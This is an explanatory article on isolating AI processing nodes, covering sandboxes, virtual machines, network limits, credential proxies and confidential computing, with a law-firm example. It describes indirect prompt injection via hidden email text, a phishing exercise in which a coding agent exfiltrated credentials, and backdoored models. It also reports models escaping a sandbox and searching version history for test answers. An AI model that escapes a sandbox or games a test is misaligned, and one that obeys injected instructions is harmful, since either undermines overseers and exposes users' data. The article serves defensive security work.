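# Isolated processing nodes in AI deployments: what they keep out and what still gets through

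## What is an isolated node, and whom is it meant to keep out?

An isolated processing node is a machine, virtual machine or enclave that runs AI work behind an enforced boundary that permits few connections. It usually runs a large language model, a program that produces text in response to text, along with the search functions and tools around it. Organisations use these nodes when they want a model to handle material they would not paste into a public chatbot, such as client files or patient records, or when the model itself is worth stealing.

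The phrase has no standard definition. Engineers and vendors use a handful of overlapping terms, and Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, list harmonized terminology among the things that the field still has to produce. In practice the boundary takes one of these forms, or several at once:

- A sandbox limits which files, system functions and network addresses a program can reach. The program usually still shares an operating system with everything else on the machine.
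- A virtual machine has an operating system of its own. A hypervisor, the software that divides one physical computer into several virtual ones, keeps it apart from its neighbours.
- A dedicated server gives one customer the whole physical machine.
- A hardware enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), is an area whose memory the host system and its administrators are not supposed to read or alter.
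- An air-gapped cluster is a group of machines with no network connection to the outside.

One company may use several of these. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, runs code for its chat site in containers (a kind of sandbox) on its own servers, sandboxes its coding agent on the user's computer, and runs its desktop assistant's code in a virtual machine, according to its 2026 engineering post *How we contain Claude across products*.

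Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) offers more precise terms. It reserves "complete isolation" for a system whose compartments exchange no information or control. No useful AI node meets that standard, because users have to send questions and receive answers. The paper's "protected subsystem" is a closer fit. It is a set of programs and data in its own domain that outsiders can call only at designated entry points. The paper also defines "confinement", which means letting a borrowed program use data while preventing it from releasing them. Customers hope for much the same from a model that somebody else trained.

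### Counting the ways in and out

A system's attack surface is the full set of openings in its boundary, meaning all the points where an attacker can send input to the system, take data out of it or change how it runs. Michael Howard of Microsoft introduced the idea informally, and Manadhata, Kaynar and Wing (2007) defined it precisely in *A Formal Model for A System's Attack Surface*.

They model a system as a state machine whose environment has three parts: a user, who represents the adversary; a data store; and the other systems that the modeled system communicates with. The attack surface is then a triple, ⟨M, C, I⟩.

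- M is the set of entry points and exit points. An entry point is any method (a callable piece of the system's code) that receives data from the environment, and an exit point is any method that sends data to it. The definition is recursive, so a login routine counts as an entry point even if the text reaches it only by way of a web interface.
- C is the set of channels, such as network sockets, through which someone outside can call those methods.
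- I is the set of untrusted data items. These are files, database records and other data that persist between runs, that both the system and the user can see, and that an entry point reads or an exit point writes.

The 2007 definition counts files that the system reads as part of the attack surface, just as it does network ports. People tend to overlook the files, but an attacker who never connects to the system can write one today and wait for the system to read it next week.

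Manadhata and colleagues weight each opening by the damage an attacker could do through it and the effort of using it, so a method that runs with full control of the machine adds more to the attack surface than one that runs with an ordinary user's rights. They also prove that a system with a larger attack surface is open to more potential attacks by the same attacker. The metric measures exposure rather than code quality, so a system with a small surface can still have a fatal bug in the one place that remains open. The empirical support is modest. Earlier counts ranked Windows Server 2003 as less exposed than Windows XP and Windows 2000, which matched what people already believed about those systems but doesn't show that it had fewer break-ins.

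The size of the attack surface also doesn't determine what an attacker gains by getting through. The usual rule for limiting that gain is the principle of least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They wanted to limit damage and to have fewer privileged programs to audit when something goes wrong. Engineers now often speak of the blast radius, the most damage that a compromised component could do with the access it has. Anthropic argues that better training and safeguards have made its agents less likely to fail, but that the blast radius keeps growing as people give those agents more access.

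Any claim about a boundary also depends on the trusted computing base, the hardware and software that must work correctly for the security guarantee to hold. *Trusted computing base (TCB)*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it as all the protection mechanisms, including firmware, that enforce a security policy. An entry of the same name from ATIS, a telecommunications standards body, adds that enforcement depends not only on correct, protected mechanisms but also on correctly entered settings, so an administrator who mistypes a rule can defeat a firewall that has no flaws itself.

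### One question, from request to tool call

An imaginary law firm has an assistant that uses the firm's contracts and incoming mail to answer questions. The firm's isolated node is a virtual machine with a graphics processor, rented from a cloud provider. The node contains the model, a search index with copies of the contracts and mail, and a small control program that passes text between them and runs the assistant's tools. The lawyers' laptops, the mail server and the firm's main document archive are outside the node. The tools let the assistant open further documents, save a draft in a client's folder and send mail through the firm's server.

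A lawyer asks an AI assistant whether a client can leave a supply contract before the end of the year, and asks it to email the client a short note with the deadline.

The request travels over the network to the node. The control program turns it into a search of the index and selects the best-matching passages: the termination clause, an amendment from last spring, and two emails from the supplier. This is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches for documents and adds them to the model's input before it answers. The firm needs RAG because the model wasn't trained on these contracts.

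Next the control program joins the firm's standing instructions (the system prompt), the lawyer's question and the retrieved passages into one text, with the instructions first. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025) traces many weaknesses of such applications to this step, because instructions and data reach the model through the same channel.

The model then computes an answer from that text using its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The weights are stored as a very large but ordinary set of files, and anyone who copies them can run the model on other machines.

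So far, the output is only text on a lawyer's screen. Sending the note to the client requires a tool call. The model produces a structured request to send mail, with an address and a message. The control program carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. The model then produces either another request or the final answer. A model that calls tools in a loop to finish a task is an agent. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) uses a stricter definition, in which an agent also keeps a persistent memory and coordinates with other agents, with little or no human intervention between steps. The firm's assistant runs the same loop but doesn't meet this definition, because it has no other agents to work with.

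Now suppose the supplier's side added white text on a white background to one of its two emails, with instructions for any AI system that processes the message to give the notice period as ninety days when the contract says thirty, or to email the whole file to an outside address. This is indirect prompt injection, an attack in which instructions hidden in content the model reads, such as a document or web page, change what it does. The supplier's side never logs in to anything. NIST distinguishes this from direct attacks, where the attacker is the person typing, and notes that indirect attacks often harm the user.

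The path of this one question shows that even a small deployment has a large attack surface. The node takes in questions, new mail for the index, tool results, software updates, model files and administrators' commands. It sends out answers, drafts, mail and log entries. Every email in the index is an untrusted data item in the 2007 sense, because a stranger can write one. Part of the path lies outside the node. Forough and colleagues caution that a boundary around one component does not automatically cover the rest of the chain, and document stores and external tools are the parts most often left out.

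### Who might attack the assistant

Anthropic divides the risks of AI systems into three types: user misuse, model misbehaviour and external attackers. The third type includes both a poisoned document and a conventional break-in at the network proxy. When judging a boundary, it helps to divide threats more finely, by what each attacker already controls.

| Attacker | What it controls | What it is after |
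|---|---|---|
| Outsider on the network | Its own computers, and traffic it can send to the node or intercept | Client files, passwords, a ransom |
| Another customer on the same hardware | A virtual machine next to the firm's, with any code it likes | The neighbour's data |
| Operator or malicious insider | The host computer and its storage, or a valid administrator account | Unnoticed copies, altered results |
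| Thief of weights | Varies: a stolen login, a bribed employee, a disk | A working copy of the model |
| Supplier of tampered software or models | The contents of a file before the firm installs it | A hidden way in, or wrong answers on cue |
| Author of content the model will read | One email, contract or web page | Changed answers, leaked files, misused tools |
| Careless or deceived user | A legitimate login and all that it opens | A finished job; in the deceived case, a stranger's aim |
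| The model itself | The files and tools that the firm connected to it | Completion of the task by a route nobody authorised |

The table does not show attackers' resources. Outsiders range from opportunistic criminals to nation states, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, the security company Irregular's summary of a report it wrote with the research organisation RAND. The full report by RAND (2024) sorts attackers into five levels of capacity and collects expert estimates of what each level could do to an average technology company with ordinary security. The estimates rated eight attack methods as probably infeasible for the three lower levels and feasible for one or both of the upper two. The experts disagreed most about those upper levels, so anyone planning against a state has less certain estimates to work from.

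The neighbour and the cloud operator are on the list because the firm rents its computing. If it moved the assistant to a server in its own basement, its IT staff would be the operator. According to Forough and colleagues, a compromised cloud operator could inspect the weights, copy the conversation history or change tool results in transit. An ordinary virtual machine's trusted computing base includes the provider's hypervisor, so a firm that lists the operator as an attacker needs a smaller one. The experts RAND consulted also came to agree that insiders are a significant source of risk. An insider may start out loyal, since the methods in RAND's report include bribery and extortion as well as placing a candidate in a job.

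Weight thieves are defined by what they want to steal, and they may attack from any of the other positions. RAND counts 38 ways to steal weights in nine categories, including password cracking, digital access to air-gapped networks and armed break-ins. The risk to the law firm depends on its model. If it downloaded one that the developer gives away, there is nothing to steal. If it trained the model further on client contracts, a thief may be able to recover client text from the weights. NIST documents that attackers can sometimes extract training data from a model. Some secrets cannot be confined to a node. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up on the theft of research ideas, points out that such ideas are spread across source code, messages and people's memories, and that a short conversation can reveal some of them.

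A supplier can tamper with a model before the node starts up and may never need a connection to the node afterwards. The tampered model can carry a backdoor, a behaviour that stays dormant until a certain word or phrase appears in the input. NIST cites research in which backdoors survived both further training by the customer and added safety training.

An author of content has what NIST calls resource control, the power to modify something that the model will take in at run time. This is about the easiest position on the list to obtain. Opposing counsel has it just by having the firm's email address. Forough and colleagues cite the 2025 EchoLeak exploit, in which one malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant send out sensitive data without any action by the user.

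A careless user can do harm by telling the assistant to skip a check that is holding up a filing, and a deceived user by passing on someone else's instructions in good faith. In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tested the second case by sending a colleague an ordinary-looking request for help with a prompt ready to paste. One of the prompt's setup steps told the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to read a file of cloud credentials, encode it and send it to an outside address. The employee ran it. In 25 later runs of the prompt, the agent sent the credentials out 24 times. Because this was a single prompt in an internal exercise, the result is little evidence of how often staff fall for such requests, but it suggests that the agent will rarely stop the theft once someone has run the prompt.

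The model is the unusual entry because it can breach the boundary without anyone attacking. Anthropic reports that its models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task, and have looked through a project's version history to find the answers to a coding test. The models seem to have taken shortcuts that no rule had closed, with no sign of hostility to the people in charge, but the effect on the node's boundary is the same as in an attack. Gekker and colleagues rank threat modelling of AI systems that attack their own hosting infrastructure fifth among their most cost-effective priorities. This possibility also makes the model hard to place on a diagram. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), from the security firm NCC Group, treats machine learning models as assets, controls and threat actors at once. The law firm's model is an asset as a set of weights, a control if the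 firm relies on it to withhold one client's file from another client's lawyer, and a threat actor as soon as a hidden line in an email steers it.

### Three things a boundary might protect

"Secure" can mean at least three things for the firm. Confidentiality means that client files do not reach people who should not have them. Integrity means that files, answers and actions are what they should be, and availability means that the assistant works when a lawyer needs it. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder described the corresponding violations as unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification and unauthorised denial of use. They added that an intruder can change information without being able to see it.

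One email can attack any of the three. Researchers have shown that injected instructions can make a mail assistant forward messages to an attacker's inbox, make a model produce false summaries or suppress a source, and tie up the model in a long task before it answers. NIST catalogues all of these attacks. Only the forwarded mail needs a route from the node to the attacker. The wrong notice period reaches the lawyer in the answer, which the firm built the node to provide. A rule that blocks all traffic to outside addresses therefore helps against the leak but not against the wrong notice period. Similarly, hardware that hides memory from the cloud operator is meant to protect confidentiality and doesn't stop the operator from cutting the power.

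Published work on isolation tends to focus on confidentiality and integrity. Forough and colleagues judge enclave-based defences for agents against nine security goals, including input confidentiality, tool-call integrity and the freshness of results, but availability is not one of them. For a law firm, putting confidentiality first, then integrity, then availability is probably right most of the time. A leaked file can't be taken back, whereas a lawyer who opens the contract may catch a wrong date, and an outage usually means losing an afternoon's work. The firm might rank the three differently on the day a notice period runs out.

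## How does isolation remove ways in and out of a node?

Isolation shrinks a node's attack surface with two kinds of boundary. Software boundaries limit which files, devices and operating-system functions a program can reach on its own machine. Network boundaries limit which machines can connect to each other. An air gap doesn't provide the protections of an operating-system sandbox, even though people tend to rank all these boundaries on one scale, with the sandbox near the bottom and the air gap at the top. If every program on an air-gapped server runs with full control of the machine, a flaw in one of them exposes everything on it.

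### Sandboxes, user-space kernels and virtual machines

The kernel, the core of an operating system, enforces an operating-system sandbox. A program must make a system call to the kernel to open a file or use the network, and the kernel checks each call against the sandbox's rules. Bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS work this way, and so do ordinary containers. The law firm could put such a sandbox around its assistant's tools to hide the administrators' files, make the contracts read-only and refuse network connections.

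The program still makes system calls directly to the kernel that is supposed to restrain it. gVisor's developers, who make a competing kind of sandbox, describe such a program as "only one system call away from host compromise". Blocking risky calls helps, but software needs many different calls to work. According to *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020), a trivial Linux program uses 15 different system calls and a typical Ubuntu installation needs 224.

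The kernel is also very large, with more than 43 million lines of code in Linux 7.2 (*More than 43 Million Lines of Code in Linux Kernel 7.2*, Linux Pro Magazine, 2026). One sandbox depends on less code than that, because more than half of the kernel's code is drivers (Leemhuis, *Linux breaks through the 40 million line mark*), and a given server uses only a few of them.

gVisor puts a second kernel between the program and the host. This kernel, the Sentry, runs as an ordinary program and answers system calls with its own code. If the sandboxed program asks for its process number, the Sentry looks it up in a private table and the host never sees the request. Some requests do need the host, and for those the Sentry makes calls of its own from a short list, while a helper process opens files on its behalf. gVisor (2019) gave figures for the reduction: out of about 350 Linux system calls, the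 Sentry supported 237 and needed at most 68 from the host, 53 of them for basic operation and 15 for networking. To break out, an attacker would normally have to defeat both the Sentry and the host kernel, which share no code. The firm would still have to trust the Sentry, the helper and the parts of Linux behind those 68 calls.

A virtual machine relies on the processor to enforce the boundary. The untrusted program gets its own guest kernel, and the design assumes that an attacker may take that kernel over. The virtual machine monitor, which imitates disks, network cards and other devices, stands between the guest and the host. Monitors can be large too. Agache and colleagues report that QEMU, a popular monitor, has over 1.4 million lines of code, and that KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines, adds another 120,000.

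Amazon built Firecracker, a virtual machine monitor of about 50,000 lines of code, to replace QEMU. It is that small mostly because it leaves features out. The stripped-down virtual machines it runs are called microVMs. Firecracker gave them only a network device, a disk, a serial port and part of a keyboard controller, whereas QEMU supports more than 40 devices. A sandbox around the monitor limited it to 24 system calls. Firecracker still uses the host's Linux kernel for scheduling, memory and storage, so that kernel stays in the trusted computing base. The 2020 design also didn't support graphics processors, so the law firm could have run its assistant's tools in such a microVM but would have needed a different kind of virtual machine for the model.

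*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compares five products for running AI-written code on a single server with default settings. The table shows three of them. The 14 attack routes are kernel features that past exploits relied on. Reaching one of these features does not mean an attack through it would succeed.

| Measure | Container (Daytona) | gVisor | Firecracker (E2B) |
|---|---|---|---|
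| Different host system calls observed | 57–62 | 33–41 | 13 |
| Host system calls that the filter allows | No filter in this product; Docker's default allows 361 | 84 | 55 |
| Attack routes within reach, out of 14 | 11 | 5 | 7 |
| Flaws published in 24 months | 4, all escapes | 3, no escapes | 2, both of a type that could permit escape |

Containers do worst on every row, but Daytona runs in a privileged mode that switches off Docker's usual filter, so a carefully configured container should do better. The order of the other two depends on the row. A second microVM product, arrakis, left 12 of the 14 attack routes within reach, more than the container did, partly because its default image gave guest programs a working virtualization device of their own. gVisor's *Security Model* cautions against assuming that virtualization hardware makes a system safer by itself. These results support that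 warning, although gVisor's developers have an interest in giving it.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov found 11 published flaws in five isolation engines over two years, against about 3,500 in the Linux kernel. A container exposes its host to any of those kernel flaws that an ordinary program can trigger, while a microVM mostly confines them to the guest. A low count can reflect a lack of testing, however. One engine, libkrun, had no published flaws, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov refused to rank it on that measure because it had no public testing program that might have found any. Small boundaries also grow, and Firecracker had reached 85,000 lines of code and 55 permitted calls by 2026.

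The comparison doesn't cover macOS. *SideKernel* (2026), which describes a microVM sandbox for Apple computers, treats the relative strength of Seatbelt, the macOS sandbox, as an open research question. A process under Seatbelt shares the host's kernel, as a container does, but the kernel enforces detailed policies on it, so Seatbelt's relative strength probably depends on the attacker.

### Dedicated machines and network boundaries

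On a dedicated server, no other customer's virtual machine runs on the same processor or graphics card, so other customers can't use shared hardware to attack the firm's node or spy on it. The provider's allocation system enforces this separation, and the firm still has to trust that system, the machine's firmware and the provider's staff. Hardware enclaves are meant to reduce how much the firm has to trust the staff. Renting a dedicated server doesn't close any network connections.

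Network segmentation puts the node on its own section of the network, behind a firewall that accepts connections only from listed machines. An egress allowlist restricts outgoing traffic to listed destinations. The firewall, or a proxy that relays the traffic, has to run outside the node, because an attacker who controlled the node could otherwise rewrite the rules. The firm still has to trust the firewall, the proxy, the rules its administrators wrote and every service on the list, since data can also leave through an approved destination.

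Some software sandboxes lack this control. *Sandlock* (2026) points out that bubblewrap has no list of permitted hosts, so developers have to add a separate proxy. *Aegis OS* (2026) shows one way to connect a proxy, which is to cut the sandbox off from the whole network, including the proxy, and then open a single relay between the sandbox and the proxy. Each sandbox must present its own random token because several agents share the host, and one could otherwise use another's permissions.

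*Tracekit Box* (2026) identifies allowlisting by domain name as the common approach, but this is a fairly weak check. Claude Code's built-in proxy, for example, reads the host name that the program supplies and does not decrypt the traffic. Anthropic's documentation for this feature, *Sandboxing*, warns that a program might name a permitted host and reach a different one behind it. Administrators can install a proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic, but they must then trust another piece of software with all of the unencrypted data.

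A one-way link, or data diode, lets data travel in only one direction. In a typical design, an optical cable has a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so the hardware enforces the direction. If the link points into the node, it can deliver documents but can't carry data out. An outward link can carry logs without letting anyone send commands back through it. The firm still has to trust the link and the software that reads the data at the receiving end. The lawyers could not use the assistant over a single one-way link, because a question-and-answer service needs traffic in both directions. Adding a second link in the opposite direction would restore the service but also give data a way out.

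An air gap removes every network entry and exit. It depends partly on the absence of cables and active radios, and partly on staff discipline. Documents and updates still have to get in, usually on a portable drive. gVisor's developers say their sandbox does not address attacks from a storage device with a malicious file system. Operators therefore still have to trust the code that reads the drive and the people who carry it.

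### Why file limits and network limits need each other

Suppose the firm restricts which files its assistant's tools can read but leaves the network open. A hijacked tool can then send out any file it is allowed to read. If the firm instead blocks the network but lets the tools write anywhere, the attacker can still get files out, but less directly. The hijacked tool adds a line to the nightly backup script. The backup program runs outside the sandbox with its own network connection, so it sends the files out when it next runs.

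Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) gives both halves of this argument as the reason for building file and network limits together. The documentation also describes less obvious routes. Write access to a shell's start-up file can let an attacker run commands the next time the user opens a terminal. Access to the local socket that controls Docker, a popular container system, effectively gives control of the host. That socket looks like a file, so an administrator who thinks only about internet addresses could easily leave it accessible.

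Claude Code's sandbox is fairly loose by default. Commands can write only inside the working folder, but they can read almost the entire computer unless someone adds exclusions. The sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start, while the agent's built-in file tools follow a separate permission system. If the sandbox cannot start, the agent shows a warning and runs the commands without it, unless an administrator has changed the setting. With these defaults, preventing a leak depends mostly on the network limit.

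### Credentials that never enter the node

A program cannot reveal a key it has never held. This matters more for AI agents than for ordinary software, because a prompt can persuade an agent to reveal a key it holds. *CapSeal* (2026) describes a component as dangerous when text can steer it and it also has outside connections. Such a component can copy a key into a log, a tool request or a paraphrase, so searching its output for the original string may not catch the leak.

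The usual remedy is a proxy outside the boundary that adds the credential after the request has left the node. The web version of Claude Code does this for git, which developers use to store and share code. The program inside the sandbox identifies itself with a limited credential that only the proxy accepts. The proxy checks the request, including which branch of the project the agent is trying to change, before attaching the real access token and forwarding the request to GitHub. Attackers who take over the sandbox get the limited credential, which they can't use to log in to GitHub directly.

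In a small test reported in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026), a program inside a sandbox asked GitHub for account details without supplying a credential, and the request succeeded because a vault outside the sandbox had added one. A search of the sandbox's 20 environment variables and 12 common storage locations found no secret. The test covered one setup and a fixed list of locations, so it shows that keeping credentials outside the sandbox can work, but not that every product does it correctly.

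Keeping the key outside the node prevents theft but not misuse. *Aegis OS* gives the example of an agent that may use a GitHub token only on GitHub's own address. The agent can still ask GitHub to publish private code on a public page, and the proxy will add the token as usual. The law firm has the same problem with mail. If the mail server's password stays in a relay outside the node, someone who hijacks the assistant can't take the password and log in next month, but they can still ask the relay to send a message today. The relay therefore has to check what each request does, for example by accepting only recipients that a lawyer has already approved.

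### The law firm's inventory

Before isolation, the firm's node has eight interfaces that an administrator would recognise:

- the query API, the network service that takes questions and returns answers
- a remote shell for administrators
- monitoring software
- package updates
- outbound web access
- the mail connector
- document ingestion, which copies contracts and mail into the search index
- a graphics processor that other customers' jobs also use

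A sandbox, gVisor or a microVM around the tools removes none of these completely, but it does remove lower-level openings, such as system calls and devices, and it can deny the tools web access. An attacker can still reach whatever the firm connects to the sandbox, as gVisor's developers acknowledge of their own product.

With a dedicated server, the node no longer shares a graphics processor. Segmentation and an allowlist remove general web access and restrict the query API, the mail connector and monitoring to named machines. If the firm replaces the node whenever it needs a change, it can also remove the remote shell and live package updates. Agache and colleagues report that Amazon patches the servers behind its Lambda service by shutting them down and starting new ones from an updated image. The image is still a way into the node, but staff can test it before the node handles any client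 data.

A one-way link into the node would let documents in but block outgoing mail, monitoring and network replies. An air gap then removes this last network connection. The table compares a well-isolated node that stays on the network with an air-gapped one.

| Interface | Connected node: dedicated server, segment, allowlist | Air-gapped node |
|---|---|---|
| Query API | Questions and answers, for the firm's laptops only | Questions and answers at a local keyboard and screen |
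| Remote shell | None; staff replace the image | None |
| Monitoring | Logs to one collector | Logs that staff read on site |
| Package updates | None while running; new versions come in the image | New versions on a portable drive |
| Outbound web | None | None |
| Mail connector | The firm's mail relay only | None; staff copy mail in as documents |
| Document ingestion | Contracts and mail from the firm's archive | Contracts and mail on a portable drive |
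| Shared graphics processor | None | None |

Questions, documents and answers appear in both columns. The firm can't remove them without giving up the assistant, because its job is to take in questions and documents and produce answers. The supplier's email with the white text therefore reaches the air-gapped index as soon as somebody copies the week's mail across, and it can still make the assistant give the wrong notice period.

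Inventories like this one tend to miss document sources, because people don't usually think of an ordinary workplace tool as an entry point. After an internal security exercise, Anthropic shared a working attack prompt in Slack, its workplace chat system. Someone then pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The team added a distinctive string to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

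### Three designs from one company

Anthropic has published its reasons for using a different boundary in each of its three main agent products. On its chat site, claude.ai, the model's code runs in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, with a file system that lasts for one session. The code never reaches the user's computer, so the boundary has to protect Anthropic's infrastructure and keep customers apart. This limits the damage a failure could cause, but it also limits the work the agent can do, since it has no lasting workspace.

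Claude Code needs access to the developer's own files and commands. Anthropic first relied on permission prompts, which let the agent read freely but required approval before it wrote a file, ran a command or used the network. Users approved about 93% of the prompts. Most of the requests may have been harmless, but Anthropic also reports that users paid less attention to each prompt as the number grew. It then added the bubblewrap and Seatbelt sandbox, which lets the agent work without interruption inside the project folder and denies network access by default.

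In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. This figure counts interruptions and doesn't directly measure how many attacks the sandbox stopped. The likely safety benefit is that developers read the remaining prompts more carefully, but Anthropic doesn't report whether they did.

The third product, Claude Cowork, is a desktop assistant for office workers, who can't be expected to judge a shell command. Its first version ran entirely inside a local virtual machine with its own Linux kernel. The virtual machine had access to a folder the user chose and to the assistant's settings folder. Passwords stayed in the host computer's credential store. Users could make the chosen folder read-only, or let the assistant edit files but not delete them.

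Anthropic later moved the agent's control loop out of the virtual machine, leaving only code execution inside, because the whole product became unusable when the machine failed to start, and the assistant couldn't help diagnose the fault. Anthropic says the move had little effect on security, because the virtual machine still restricts the code that the agent runs. That seems fair for the code, but the loop now runs outside the virtual machine, on the user's computer, and reads untrusted text. In the original design, nothing outside the virtual machine could grant an exception, which Anthropic had counted as an advantage over Claude Code.

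In the February 2026 phishing exercise, the attack arrived through the user, and Claude Code almost always sent out the credentials. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment work against such an attack. Its model-level defences check for actions that depart from what the user wants, and here the user had supplied the instruction. Anthropic believes a human contractor with the same script would have done the same thing. An egress rule that blocks the outside address and a file rule that keeps the credentials folder out of reach both work regardless of anyone's intent.

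The conclusion goes a little further than one prompt can support. A future model might refuse to send credentials to a stranger no matter who asks, though it would presumably fail some of the time. The more practical problem is that Claude Code's default settings don't supply both of those limits. Commands can read the credentials folder unless someone excludes it, and contacting a new domain triggers a permission prompt that the deceived employee might well approve. Administrators can block unlisted domains outright, exclude folders from reading and disable the option to run commands outside the sandbox. If the law firm wants protection against a lawyer who pastes in somebody else's prompt, its administrators have to set the limits so that the lawyer can't waive them.

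## Can a node be closed to the people who run it?

The law firm's administrators can set limits that a lawyer can't waive, but they can't restrict the cloud provider. The provider's hypervisor creates the firm's virtual machine and, as Forough and colleagues warn, can read its memory even if the application has its own protections. Encrypting the disk and the network connection doesn't prevent this, because the model has to work on decrypted text.

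Administrators' access can expose customers' data even when no administrator intends it. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company's 2024 account of its cloud service for AI requests, gives examples. An administrator who backs up a failing server during an outage may copy customers' data along with everything else. A load balancer, which spreads requests across servers, may log thousands of those requests in readable form while someone troubleshoots it. Ransomware gangs also target administrators' passwords, because those passwords give them the same access.

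Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with data without decrypting it, which would solve the problem in principle. But *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik et al., 2025) puts its overhead at up to 10,000 times, which is too much for a large language model. The practical alternative is a processor that prevents the operator from accessing the data inside it.

### Encrypted memory and a signed report

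Confidential computing uses trusted execution environments (TEEs) to protect data while a processor works on it. The processor encrypts whatever the protected program writes to main memory, using a key that the hypervisor has no access to. The hypervisor can still start and stop the program, but it can't read the program's data.

Intel's older design, SGX, protects a single program, while its newer one, TDX, and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. Chrapek and colleagues found TDX much easier to work with because ordinary software runs in it unchanged, but the customer then has to trust an entire guest operating system. The law firm would probably accept that and put the model, the search index and the control program in one confidential virtual machine. Its trusted computing base would then include the processor, its firmware and everything inside the virtual machine, but no longer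 the provider's hypervisor.

Encrypted memory alone gives the firm no assurance, because the provider could start the firm's software in an ordinary virtual machine and claim it was protected, or add a logging program to the disk image. The firm therefore needs evidence before it sends any data. The node produces this evidence in steps, which *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) describes for TDX.

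1. As the virtual machine starts, the system computes a hash of each component, a short fingerprint that changes if the component changes. It adds each fingerprint to a register that software can extend but not overwrite: new value = H(old value ‖ fingerprint), where H is the hash function and ‖ means "joined to". A missing, altered or reordered component produces a different final value. This is measured boot.
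2. The virtual machine requests a signed report. The report holds the register values, the version of the security firmware and 64 bytes that the virtual machine fills in itself. Those bytes usually include a random number that the verifier has just sent, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
3. The verifier checks the signature. One Intel-signed enclave signs the report, a second vouches for the first with a key particular to that processor, and an Intel certificate vouches for that key.
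4. The verifier compares the register values with those it expects from the software it approved.

Steps 2 to 4 are attestation. The firm's verifier could be a small server in its office that holds the key to the encrypted search index. The virtual machine puts a fingerprint of its public key in the 64 bytes, and the office server encrypts the index key with that public key only if every check succeeds. Until then, nobody at the provider can open the index stored on its computers.

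Attestation identifies the software, but someone still has to decide whether to trust it. Rezabek and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's Azure cloud, which runs a helper layer called a paravisor inside customers' confidential virtual machines. Before Microsoft released an open-source version, customers couldn't build the layer themselves to work out what its fingerprint should be. Attestation also doesn't cover the text that programs read, so it wouldn't detect the hidden instructions in the supplier's email.

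### From the processor to the graphics card

A large model normally runs on graphics processors (GPUs), so the client's text and the weights soon leave the protected processor. For years, the protection stopped there. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how it now extends to the GPUs in a server with Intel TDX and NVIDIA B200s.

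The GPU starts in a confidential mode and produces its own attestation report. The verifier checks this report together with the Intel report, and the GPU releases its session keys only after the whole chain has passed. Data then travels over PCIe, the link between processor and GPU. The driver encrypts each block inside the virtual machine and places it in a shared buffer, and the GPU decrypts it on arrival. Commands to the GPU also go through an encrypted channel. If the model is spread over several GPUs, they encrypt what they send each other over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs.

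The previous generation, the H100, has gaps in this chain. According to Chrapek and colleagues, it doesn't encrypt its own memory, and it leaves NVLink unprotected, so several H100s working on one confidential model have to exchange data through the host processor. They report that the Blackwell generation fixes both faults, but they couldn't rent a Blackwell GPU in confidential mode to test this. A firm whose model fits on one H100 can accept the NVLink gap, but one with a larger model has a good reason to ask for the newer hardware.

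### What the protection costs in speed

The figures below compare the same workload with and without confidential mode. Throughput is the number of tokens (pieces of words) the system produces per second.

| Hardware | Workload | Loss of throughput | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 NVL, rented from Azure | Llama2 7B | 4–8%, less with larger batches and longer inputs | Chrapek and colleagues |
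| One Intel server processor with TDX, no GPU | Llama2 | 5.5–10.7% | Chrapek and colleagues |
| Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters), long answers | About 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s | The same | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| One B200, serving software as shipped | Qwen3-8B | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s | Training | 10–13% | Asad and Grunseid |

The same GPU can lose under 1% or nearly 40%, depending on the software. Asad and Grunseid traced most of the difference to commands and small transfers, since the GPU's arithmetic runs at almost full speed. Each job that the processor submits to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode, so

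added time per step ≈ number of submissions × 12 microseconds.

For a 9-billion-parameter model that makes about 185 submissions for each step of its answer, the formula predicts 2.2 milliseconds of delay per step. In a test, the step time rose by 2.28 milliseconds, from 4.51 to 6.79, and throughput fell by a third. Bundling the submissions removes most of this slowdown, as does a patch that lets the GPU keep working while the processor collects the last token. The slowdown from encrypting NVLink is harder to avoid. Encryption reduces bandwidth by roughly 10% when GPUs pool their results, and the effect on the whole job depends on what share of the time they spend pooling.

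The 1.5% and 3% figures probably understate the loss for a law firm's workload. They come from prompts of about 1,000 tokens with answers twice as long, while the firm's assistant reads long contracts and writes short answers. In a test with 256-token answers on four GPUs, the loss grew from 9% with a 4,000-token input to 14.5% with a 32,000-token one. Asad and Grunseid had switched off some speed features for that test, so the absolute numbers are on the high side. A model that fits on one GPU avoids the NVLink overhead, and the largest loss they measured in that setup with patched software was 6.5%.

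Both groups have some stake in the results. Intel supported the work of Chrapek and colleagues, and Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, though they publish bad results as well as good ones. Asad and Grunseid also assume in their benchmark that the protection works, and measure only its overhead.

Search can also run inside the enclave with little loss of performance. Chrapek and colleagues ran a full document-search system, including its database, under TDX and lost 6–7%. They also found that for a small model with few simultaneous users, a confidential GPU can cost up to twice as much per token as an ordinary processor with TDX. A small firm with modest needs might not need the GPU or the longer chain of trust that comes with it.

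### Private Cloud Compute

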